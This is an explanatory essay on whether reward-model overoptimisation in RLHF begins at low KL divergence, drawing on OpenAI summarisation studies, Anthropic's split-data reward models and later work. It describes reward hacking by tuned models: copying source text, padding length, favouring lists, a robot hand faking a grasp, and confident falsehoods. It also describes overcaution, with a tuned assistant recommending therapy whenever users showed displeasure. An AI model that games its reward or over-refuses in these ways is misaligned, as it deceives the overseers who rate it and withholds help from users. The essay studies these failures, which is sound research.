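# Whether reward-model overoptimisation begins already at low KL divergence from the base model

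## What overoptimisation is, and four things "begins early" could mean

Reward model overoptimisation is a failure that can occur when developers tune a language model to score well on a reward model, a second neural network that imperfectly predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. With enough tuning, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse by more trusted measures. Writers on the subject usually treat this as an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

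The proxy reward is the score that tuning maximises. The gold reward is the more trusted score that researchers use to check it, whether it comes from human raters, a larger reward model or an answer key. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known curves of the two, in which gold reward first rises with the proxy and later falls. Few people dispute the late fall, but there is disagreement about the early stretch, where both scores rise and tuning seems to be working as intended.

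### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are example responses that people wrote, so that it answers requests instead of merely continuing them. Demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or safety rarely have one right answer for a person to write out. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers therefore move on to comparisons, because people find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one.

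The reward model learns from those choices. It is normally a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, r, for a given prompt and response. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean even odds of winning the comparison. A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues set it at the average score of their starting model.

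Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, in full sentences, and advised the reader to check a recent source in case things had changed. The person preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer and more careful in tone. The label does not record which of these qualities decided the choice. Other pairs will separate some of them, but where accuracy and polish consistently occur together, the reward model has no good way to score accuracy separately from polish.

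### Tuning a language model against the reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one called PPO, for proximal policy optimisation) changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Over many rounds the model drifts away from where it began. To limit the drift, developers commonly maximise

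average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is the one from which tuning starts, KL is a measure of distance from it, and β sets the price of moving away.

Best-of-n sampling is simpler and doesn't change the model's parameters. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With thirty, it was a sentence about stirring liquid, with a higher proxy score (0.65) but a lower gold score (−0.15). With a hundred, it was a tornado. With 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Because scores on single questions are noisy, researchers plot averages over many prompts.

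KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. Draw a response from the tuned model, work out how many times more probable it is there than under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over many draws:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π is the tuned model, π_ref the reference model, x the prompt and y the response. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical models are 0 nats apart. If the tuned model always gives the same response, and the reference model gives that response a quarter of the time, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.4 nats. The divergence becomes very large when the tuned model produces responses that the reference model would almost never produce, but stays small when the tuned model only gives more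 often the responses that were already fairly common.

For best-of-n the distance has a closed formula, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives in a single integral. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's responses that it outscores. For one random draw, u is spread evenly. For the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. Putting that density into the definition of KL gives

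KL = log n − (n−1)/n

| n | KL in nats | How often a favoured trait appears, if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | over 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | over 99.9% |

The last column is calculated as 1 − 0.9^n, not measured experimentally. It assumes that one in ten of the reference model's responses have some trait, such as a confident tone, and that the reward model ranks every response with the trait above every response without it. Picking the best of ten draws then raises the trait's frequency from 10% to 65%. A tuning run that changed nothing else about the model could reach the same 65% at a KL of about 0.9 nats. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while KL stays small. So a low KL is decent evidence that tuning hasn't introduced bizarre new behaviour,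 but rather poor evidence that it hasn't made an existing behaviour more common.

The formula also treats responses as continuous, with no ties, but real text is discrete. Under a bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), best-of-n can move at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, from a reference model that has only two equally likely responses to a prompt, whereas the formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10. The formula is a good guide for long free-form answers, where any single answer is very improbable.

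A bigger problem in comparing experiments is that the same KL represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods, so "low KL" has to be defined separately for each. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the gains and to lose them, and they warn against using KL to compare the methods. Ten nats can be an early stage of a reinforcement learning run, but it is extreme for best-of-n, where it takes 60,000 draws per prompt.

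### Where the measuring starts

KL is zero at the reference model, which in the main studies has already been fine-tuned after pretraining. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned all their starting models on human demonstrations, for two passes through the data, before taking any measurements. Other experiments start from a distilled model, which has been trained to imitate another model's responses or its own responses when given a longer prompt.

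A model learns manner as well as content from demonstrations. Liu and colleagues list response style, fluency and compliance with a format among the things it learns at this stage. Some of what a critic would call learning to look good may therefore have happened before the published curves begin. Because the curves measure KL divergence only from the end of this stage, they can't fully test the claim that even the lightest tuning of a pretrained model teaches it to look good. They can test the narrower claim that a little more tuning does this to a model that has already had some.

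### The claim and the reply

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, illustrates the pessimistic view with a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while the software fails silently. He argues that tuning on human feedback works the same way, because people systematically overlook some problems and training on their approval selects for behaviour with those problems. He adds that this holds even at low capability, since selection can produce such behaviour without any cunning on the network's part. He grants that such tuning will probably fix some problems in the short term, but objects that it makes the remaining ones harder to see.

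In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one speaker expects serious trouble from optimising people's ratings even "a little bit". This is hard to convert into a claim about low KL, because the speaker's scale of optimisation extends to technology beyond present imagining, and the example of mild pressure is the modern economy.

On the other side, Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 9* of his course on tuning from human feedback that optimising the proxy makes the true objective better early in training and then worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the same pattern. Early on, a high proxy reward goes with genuine quality, but strong optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

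Lambert also answers the older charge that this sort of tuning is "just style". In Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training language models, the preference-tuning stage made the model chattier but also better at mathematics, coding and following instructions. This is evidence that preference data can teach substance, though it bears less directly on reward-model overoptimisation because that stage used direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Lambert also reports a contrary case: Qwen's developers saw human preference rise and benchmark results fall after the same kind of tuning.

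These positions conflict less than their tone suggests. Lambert says there is an early improvement. Wentworth's claim is about what that improvement consists of, so he could accept a rising curve without giving up much. One reply to his essay makes roughly this point, saying that tuning on feedback fixes some problems, hides others, and probably helps on balance "if not overused". The question is then how much of the improvement is fixing and how much is hiding, and whether anyone can measure that.

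Much also depends on the kind of mistake that raters make. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, another dialogue about AI risk, the optimist asks why biased ratings should cause more than a small loss of performance. Networks that learn to read handwritten digits still do well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label remains slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Scattered errors don't violate that condition. But if most raters prefer the same confident falsehood, the wrong label is the most common one, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce the error.

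### Four senses of "begins"

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "begins" for four different events. An invented run shows how widely the KL divergences at which they occur can differ. Suppose proxy and gold reward both start at 0, and at 1 nat from the base model the proxy has reached 1.0 and gold 0.7. Gold peaks at 1.1 at 6 nats, then declines, and drops below 0 at 30 nats.

A gap between the proxy and gold rewards appears first, and in this run it is 0.3 after the first nat. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of how far the tuning has exploited the proxy. It is also almost unavoidable. In the simplest case they analyse, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, responses that score one point higher on the proxy are on average half a point better on gold. A gap then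 exists from the first step, but the gold reward never falls, however hard one selects on the proxy. Anyone who defines overoptimisation as this gap alone can confidently say that it begins at once, but that is only a weak argument against light tuning.

Overoptimisation in the strict sense begins at the turning point, the KL at which gold reward starts to fall (6 nats in the example). Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on fresh ones. The reward model scores an overoptimised model higher on fresh prompts too, so checking that score on held-out prompts doesn't reveal the problem.

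In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, across all possible randomised policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. So for nearly every proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The theorem does not show how far a particular training run will move from its starting model before this happens.

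Under a more forgiving standard, overoptimisation begins only when gold reward falls below its starting value, at 30 nats in the example. A run can therefore be well past its peak gold reward and still not count as overoptimised. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking this way, for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. The reasoning is that past that point the designer would have done better to leave the model alone. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

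All of these events are visible on a plot of proxy and gold reward against KL, provided that the two scores share a scale. (For the gap this takes some work; Gao and colleagues had to recalibrate their proxies before comparing them.) The problem Wentworth worries about may not be visible there. Suppose that, of the 0.7 points of gold reward gained in the first nat, 0.4 came from a more confident tone and only 0.3 from better answers, so that the early gain was mostly cosmetic. If the gold measure did not reward tone, those 0.4 points would have shown up in the gap. But if it rewarded confidence as much as the proxy did, they would count as gold reward, and the curve would look the same as it would for a model whose answers had improved by the full 0.7.

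Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their experiment, which captures the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learns from but not the mismatch between those labels and what people actually want. As an example of labellers choosing what only appears right, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Wentworth explains that the hand was held in front of the ball. A second panel of raters watching from the same angle would have approved of it too.

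## Summaries judged by human raters

The most direct way to check a reward model is to tune language models against it to different degrees and ask people to judge the results. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this at OpenAI with summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using human raters' preferences as the gold reward. With more tuning, preference for the summaries rose and then fell.

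### The experiment

The posts come from TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a dataset of Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who posted it. Just over half come from a forum about relationships. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose own summary was 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words) long, to limit the effect of length on the ratings. They defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who can't read the post.

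The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the posters' summaries and used it as the reference model. Hired labellers then compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. They shifted its scores so that the posters' summaries averaged zero. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a summary's score into a predicted chance that labellers would prefer it to a typical poster's summary, so the reward model's predictions can be compared directly with the labellers' choices.

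"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested overoptimisation by using PPO to tune several language models against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version of its reward model, varying the KL penalty. Labellers compared each model's summaries with the posters' own. They judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, they preferred the models' summaries less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with their preferences, so further tuning earned higher scores for summaries that people liked less.

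OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an OpenAI post about the same experiment, also locates the peak by predicted reward: the best summaries scored roughly the same as the 99th percentile of the posters' own. One would expect the reward model to become less reliable around this point, because beyond it the model was scoring summaries above nearly everything the posters had written and presumably had few comparable examples to learn from.

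A small change in the KL penalty (β) can push a model past 10 nats. Stiennon and colleagues list three models tuned against this reward model with slightly different penalties. The model ended 3.8 nats from the reference model with β at 0.10, 9.4 nats with β at 0.07, and 19.0 nats with β at 0.05. They don't say whether these three models are points on the human-rated curve. Still, halving the penalty multiplied the KL by five, so a developer who sets β without measuring KL could easily overshoot.

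The most heavily tuned model had a KL divergence of 250 nats. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wants to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a profane plea for help. Its other summaries, including those about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend, follow much the same template. They still convey the rough gist of each post, but even untrained raters can see that they are bad, so human judgment is a very good gold measure for this kind of failure. Summaries at low KL divergence are harder for humans to judge because they are all fluent.

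Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n, drawing up to 2,048 summaries per post, which by the formula is 6.6 nats. They compared three reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Human preference peaked sooner when they selected on ROUGE than when they selected on any of the reward models, and the peak was substantially lower. ROUGE also seemed to degrade much faster under heavy selection. So the size of the early rise in human preference depends on the proxy, and the learned reward models captured something that labellers valued and word overlap missed.

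At equal average reward, labellers judged summaries from best-of-n and PPO to be of similar quality, even though the PPO models had moved further in KL. Much less selection can also produce a visible gain. In WebGPT, a project in which a model browsed the web to answer questions, OpenAI found that best-of-4 gave a significant boost to human preferences. Best-of-4 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the reference model, so the qualities people preferred were already common in that model's output.

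### When the raters are wrong

A year earlier, an overlapping team had seen human judgement fail as a gold measure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers preferred the tuned model's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. The researchers found this worrying because the model was mostly copying, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news.

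In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers disagreed with the labellers. They thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They explained the labellers' choices by suggesting that they wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." The reward model learned this shortcut, and the same labelling service then evaluated the result. Ziegler and colleagues call such evaluation "perilous", since it shows that the model has fitted the raters' judgements but not that those judgements capture what matters.

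A proxy–gold plot can't show this kind of shared error. The copying occurred in the main models, which were tuned from pretrained GPT-2 without a demonstration stage. When the team started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the copying rates were only 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. The team used one fixed KL penalty for each dataset, so the results don't show how early in tuning the copying began.

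The tuned model's summaries were also more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each model and found 26 accurate from the tuned model, against 6 from the untuned one. A copied sentence usually stays true, so the labellers' shortcut worked fairly well for judging accuracy, but it was a poor way to tell whether a summary had found the point of the post.

The labellers may also have been partly right about the news articles. Stiennon and colleagues later examined 143 comparisons in which their own labellers judged the first three sentences of an article against its human-written summary. In 20 of them, the labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences and gave explanations that made sense. Thirteen of those 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

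### What changed in data collection

The 2019 team had gathered labels continuously while the model was training, which made it hard to catch careless work before it fed into the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches instead. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed one reason to rush. New labellers went through paid training on comparisons that the researchers had already made, sometimes with immediate feedback on what the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries of it, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once one knows the story. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, tracked agreement and dismissed the weakest performers.

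In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time. With new labellers in 2020, simple copying baselines of this kind did poorly on Reddit posts. Tuning had no consistent effect on how much the models copied. The share of word pairs taken from the post fell from 49% to 46% in the larger model but rose from 49% to 53% in the smaller one.

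Labellers also agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another (77% and 73% of the time) on comparisons between summaries from the smaller reference model. In 2019, labellers had agreed with researchers less often than researchers agreed with one another (46% and 60%), though the task was harder because it involved choosing the best of four summaries rather than the better of two.

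That 77% is less reassuring for tuned models, partly because it comes from summaries at zero KL. On the main evaluations, which included the tuned models, labellers and researchers agreed 73% of the time. Labellers also agreed with one another less often when both summaries came from the same tuned model (60%) than when both came from its reference model (71%), though the 60% has a wide margin of error. Some of this drop is expected if tuning removes the obviously bad summaries and leaves pairs that are harder to judge, but the ratings still become noisier as tuning proceeds.

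An agreement rate also can't show whether the labellers' errors are scattered or share a common bias. The labellers disagreed with the researchers on 23 of every 100 pairs. Those disagreements could follow no pattern, or most of them could favour the more confident summary, and the rate would still be 77%. Any bias the researchers had would raise the rate, because they trained the labellers to match their own judgements and kept the ones who did.

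Summarisation is a fairly easy test of human judgement because the labeller has the whole post and can check each statement against it. When labellers rated summaries separately for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the tuned models beat the reference models on all three, with the biggest improvement in coverage. The larger tuned model, with 6.7 billion parameters, earned a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its reference model. These gains are unlikely to be mostly superficial, but the same confidence wouldn't be justified for answers that raters can't check.

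### Length

Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the tuned models converged to the longest length allowed. To estimate the effect of this bias, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a labeller's choice between two summaries, using which model or person wrote each one and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference between summaries of equal length.

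Adjusting for length lowered the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model over the posters' own summaries from about 70% to 65%. The comparison with the reference model bears more directly on what tuning added, and there length explains about a third of the gain. Some of that third may reflect better content, since a 45-token summary can include a fact that a 30-token one has to leave out, and coverage is where the tuned models improved most. The adjustment removes only the effect of length, so if labellers were also swayed by a confident tone or a tidy opening, the 65% still includes that effect.

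The researchers then tested the reward model for the same bias. They had people edit summaries to improve them and measured how often the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model scored it higher 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. (A table in the appendix gives slightly different figures, 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model and people favoured it at almost the same rate, 89.2% and 88.6% respectively, according to the appendix.

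So the reward model undervalued good cuts more than people did. Human raters can detect this difference, and it should appear as part of the proxy–gold gap. But people also endorsed the lengthening edits 12 points more often than the shortening ones. The lengthening edits may have been better. If not, the raters have a milder version of the same bias, and the part they share with the reward model counts as gold reward.

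In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of posters' own summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The smaller of the final reward models scored the unaltered summary higher only 34% of the time, while the larger one did so 75% of the time. Requests for advice are common in the rest of the dataset, so a summarisation model could add more of them without raising KL much. The pleas for help in the 250-nat model's summaries look like an extreme form of this, although Stiennon and colleagues don't make the connection, and they tuned that model against an earlier reward model than the ones in this test.

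The researchers adjusted for length only in their final models, not along the human-rated curve, so the adjustment can't show how much of the early gain was cosmetic. The final models were well beyond light tuning, at 14 nats from the reference model for the larger size and 18 for the smaller. The 10-nat peak may not apply to them, because the researchers tuned them against newer reward models, whose training data included summaries from models tuned against the earlier reward model. Length might account for more or less than a third of the gain at 2 nats. It could account for more because summaries already vary in length, and favouring the longer ones requires little KL divergence. Later studies of length as a source of reward bear on this question.

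A limited search turned up no study from 2025 or 2026 that used human raters at several small KL levels. Recent work tends to measure KL but use reward models instead of human raters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tracks overoptimisation along KL with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) returns to the TL;DR task and varies the KL penalty, but plots the result against a reward model's score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures KL every 50 training steps and uses a gold reward model to judge the win rate. This is largely because human preference data is expensive. Gao and colleagues wrote that researchers had often seen overoptimisation but hadn't measured it carefully because of the cost of collecting that data.

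## Two reward models trained on separate halves of the data

Researchers can check for overoptimisation by holding back half of the comparison data, training a second reward model on it, and seeing whether that model also gives the tuned responses higher scores. This is cheaper than collecting human ratings throughout a tuning run. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The two reward models agreed closely early in tuning and diverged later. This is good evidence that early tuning wasn't exploiting the quirks of one particular reward model, but the two models would also have agreed if they had both learned the same mistake.

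### The split-data test

Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. In about 96,000 comparisons they asked for help and chose the more helpful response, and in another 44,000 they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The researchers split these comparisons in half, trained a "train" reward model on one half and a "test" reward model on the other, and tuned language models against the train model only.

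They used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they tuned all seven language models against the 52-billion-parameter train model. In the other, they tuned each against a train model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes scored every run throughout.

Bai and colleagues started with models closer to a raw pretrained model than those in OpenAI's experiments, because they used no demonstration stage. They gave a pretrained model a long prompt designed to elicit helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, then trained the starting models to imitate its predictions without the prompt. They consider this much more like prompting than fine-tuning. Their early results are therefore a somewhat better test of how light tuning affects a model that hasn't already learned its manner from demonstrations. They also capped responses at 32 tokens (about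 25 words) in this experiment, which left the models little room to gain reward by writing more.

In all the runs, the train and test scores stayed close at first, and then the train score pulled ahead. With 52-billion-parameter reward models, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues call this over-optimisation, but they describe only a proxy–gold gap. Lambert, in an online book on tuning from human feedback, says a little more strongly that improvements on the train model eventually fail to transfer to the test model.

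The KL at which the scores separated is harder to determine, because Bai and colleagues locate the separation by training samples and report only that KL was typically below 100 nats. Their KL penalty did little to limit KL, since with β at 0.001 even 100 nats would lower the reward by only 0.1 points. But KL normally rises throughout a run, so the lowest values fall in the part where the two scores agreed.

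Larger reward models were more robust. When the researchers tuned small language models against equally small reward models, the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually scored their responses poorly. Small language models were already at a disadvantage, because nearly all the comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter models, whose responses differed from theirs.

An average score can also hide overoptimisation in one part of the task. Earlier in the project, many tuned models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. When they scored one run separately on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, its harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within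 the usual range. Refusing is easy to learn, so a model can overdo it long before it becomes as helpful as it could be.

### Why reward rises with the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues noticed that reward formed a roughly straight line for much of training when they plotted it against the square root of KL. They explain this with a short argument about small changes, which can be written out for a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability of response y under the reference model, and write the tuned model's probability as

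π(y) = π₀(y) × (1 + ε·s(y))

Here s(y) is positive for responses that become more likely and negative for those that become less likely, and ε is the size of the change. Because the probabilities must still add up to one, s averages zero over the reference model's responses.

The average reward is each response's reward weighted by its probability, so it changes by

gain in reward = ε × average of s(y)·r(y)

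where the average is again over the reference model's responses. Doubling ε doubles the gain. The gain could be zero if the reference model were already at a peak of the reward, but nobody had tuned it for reward, so there is no reason to expect that.

KL is the average of log(1 + ε·s) over the tuned model's responses. For small ε, that logarithm is about ε·s − ½ε²·s². Weighting it by the tuned model's probabilities and dropping the tiny terms gives

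KL ≈ ε × average of s + ε² × average of s² − ½ε² × average of s²

The first term vanishes because s averages zero, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ε² × average of s²

Doubling ε therefore quadruples KL. The reason is that KL has its minimum, zero, where the two models are identical, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. Solving for ε and substituting it into the formula for reward gives

gain in reward ≈ correlation of s and r × spread of r × √(2 × KL)

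where the spread is the standard deviation of reward across the reference model's responses.

This derivation doesn't require r to measure anything good. The same formula applies to any number one can attach to a response, such as its count of true statements or exclamation marks. Suppose response length has a standard deviation of 10 words and a correlation of 0.5 with s. Responses will then be one word longer on average at 0.02 nats and two words longer at 0.08 nats. A reward model that scored only length would also produce a straight line, so we cannot tell from the line whether the responses have improved in substance.

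The formula also suggests that the early agreement mostly means the two reward models rank the reference model's responses in much the same way, which the researchers could have checked without tuning anything. If tuning follows the train model's score as closely as possible, s is proportional to that score. When the two scores have equal spread, the rise in the test score then equals the rise in the train score multiplied by the correlation between the two scores on the reference model's responses. With a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 (an invented figure), the train score would rise by 0.20 at 0.02 nats and the test score by 0.19. The two lines would look the same on a plot, despite a 5% gap from the first step.

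Bai and colleagues instead suggest, based on the straight line, that most of the training stayed in the region where the small-change argument holds, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls a "perturbative regime". They also wonder whether this is where tuning focuses a model on some of its existing behaviours instead of teaching it new skills, though they concede that the question may be ill-defined.

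The line is weak evidence for this. For response probabilities, the approximation is good only well below 1 nat, since at half a nat the typical response's probability has already changed by about 100%. A straight line can also continue long after the approximation fails. Bai and colleagues guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves such a bound at every KL, provided that extreme rewards are no more common under the reference model than in a normal distribution. If the rewards are exactly normal, ideal tuning reaches the bound and the line stays straight. At 50 nats the average response would then score 10 standard deviations above the reference model's average, which is a large change. Gao and colleagues, who adopted the square-root scale, found a bend in their proxy scores at low KL,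 where the small-change argument should work best.

Even if the inference is right, it does little to rule out cosmetic gains. A pretrained model can already write confident nonsense, so tuning that adds no new behaviour could still make it do so more often.

### Errors that both halves contain

Bai and colleagues say that their split-data experiments aren't conclusive, because the train and test models may fail in correlated ways. A simple way to see the difficulty is to divide each score into three parts:

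train score = quality + shared bias + quirks of the first half

test score = quality + shared bias + quirks of the second half

Tuning can raise the train score by improving quality, by exploiting bias that both reward models share, or by exploiting quirks of the first half of the data. The first two raise the test score by the same amount, so only the third widens the gap between the scores. A narrow gap is therefore good evidence that tuning has exploited few of those quirks, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining gain comes from quality and how much from shared bias. In Lambert's terms, the comparison is better at detecting overfitting in the reward model than overoptimisation.

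The two reward models probably share a substantial bias. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, so both halves presumably record the tastes of the same few people. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, less than in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work. The researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing links that didn't work. A reward model trained on either half could therefore learn to give higher scores to responses with links.

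Bai and colleagues also give an example of a mistake that splitting the data would probably miss. They compared two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The other was fluent and detailed, but gave the total number of electors as 270 (it is 538). The reward models strongly favoured the second. On the test set containing this question, the 52-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong in three cases, each time scoring a polished, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers wrote the bad election answer themselves, so a lightly tuned model might not produce anything like it, but pessimists about light tuning worry about this same bias towards polished, misleading answers.

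The train and test models also started from language models pretrained on the same text. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues argue in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the split-data test may therefore have understated reward hacking. To measure the effect, they pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each one was trained on. They then trained five reward models from each language model, using part of Anthropic's helpfulness data. Each reward model selected responses by best-of-n, and the others scored its selections.

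The table shows the results for the largest model size, 3 billion parameters, with KL calculated from the best-of-n formula. The percentages are shares of the gain in the selecting model's score.

| n | KL in nats | Gain according to the selecting model | According to models with the same pretraining | According to models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.49 (90%) | 0.45 (82%) |
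| 8 | 1.2 | 1.28 | 1.14 (89%) | 1.05 (82%) |
| 32 | 2.5 | 1.71 | 1.51 (89%) | 1.38 (81%) |

A gap is already present at n = 2, the weakest selection possible, and its share of the gain hardly changes up to 2.5 nats, roughly as the small-change argument predicts. If "begins" means the first appearance of a gap, overoptimisation begins immediately here. The gap is nearly twice as large when the scoring models have different pretraining, so a second reward model built on the same pretrained model misses some of the exploitation.

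The remaining 80% or so isn't necessarily an improvement in quality. All these reward models learned from the same comparisons, and their pretraining differed only by chance. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning against the combined score of five differently pretrained reward models, the share of responses containing a list rose to roughly 50%. In the comparison data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained one, so the data gave no obvious reason to favour lists, yet the reward models shared a bias towards them. This was after a full tuning run, so it doesn't show how early lists started to become more common.

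They also evaluated their tuned models with two judges: a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, and PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2's judgements showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as KL rose. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats this as a general limit on combining automated judges, because judges with related data, architectures and preference signals can share the errors that optimisation exploits.

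### What the crowdworkers preferred

Bai and colleagues consider it the rigorous test to have people compare snapshots from different stages of tuning, and they did this for some of their final models. Crowdworkers talked to two snapshots at once and picked the better response at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where one point of reward should equal about 174 Elo points. By this measure, the models became significantly more helpful, but the improvement was significantly smaller than the reward model predicted.

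Much of the shortfall arose because tuning and the human test used different kinds of conversation. During tuning, the reward model scored single responses added to conversations that other models had written. In the human test, the snapshots wrote every response in the conversation. When the researchers had the reward model score the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came considerably closer to the human results.

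Another possible cause is that preferences aren't additive. If A beats B by two points of reward and B beats C by two, the formula implies that people will choose A over C 98% of the time, but the real figure is probably lower. The researchers also recalculated the Elo scores from the reward model's choices, ignoring the size of its scores, which made no significant difference. The remaining explanation was that the reward model rated the same responses differently from the crowdworkers, an error in the proxy that the human raters didn't share.

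Bai and colleagues don't discuss how early the shortfall appeared. Both sets of scores start from zero at the initial snapshot, so the shortfall must be small at first. Measuring it as a share of the early gain would be more useful, because a reward model that overstated every gain by a third would also produce a shortfall that started small and grew.

The predictions may have been better early on. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' preferences in 74% of comparisons between responses from the starting model, 70% of those involving best-of-n selections and 67% of those involving tuned models. Part of that decline may be because better responses are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues blame the unreliability at high scores on a lack of data there, and collecting new comparisons from tuned models helped somewhat. With the total amount of data held equal, crowdworkers preferred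 a model tuned with the new comparisons. Such data can make a reward model more accurate on unfamiliar responses, but it won't correct the crowdworkers' own biases.

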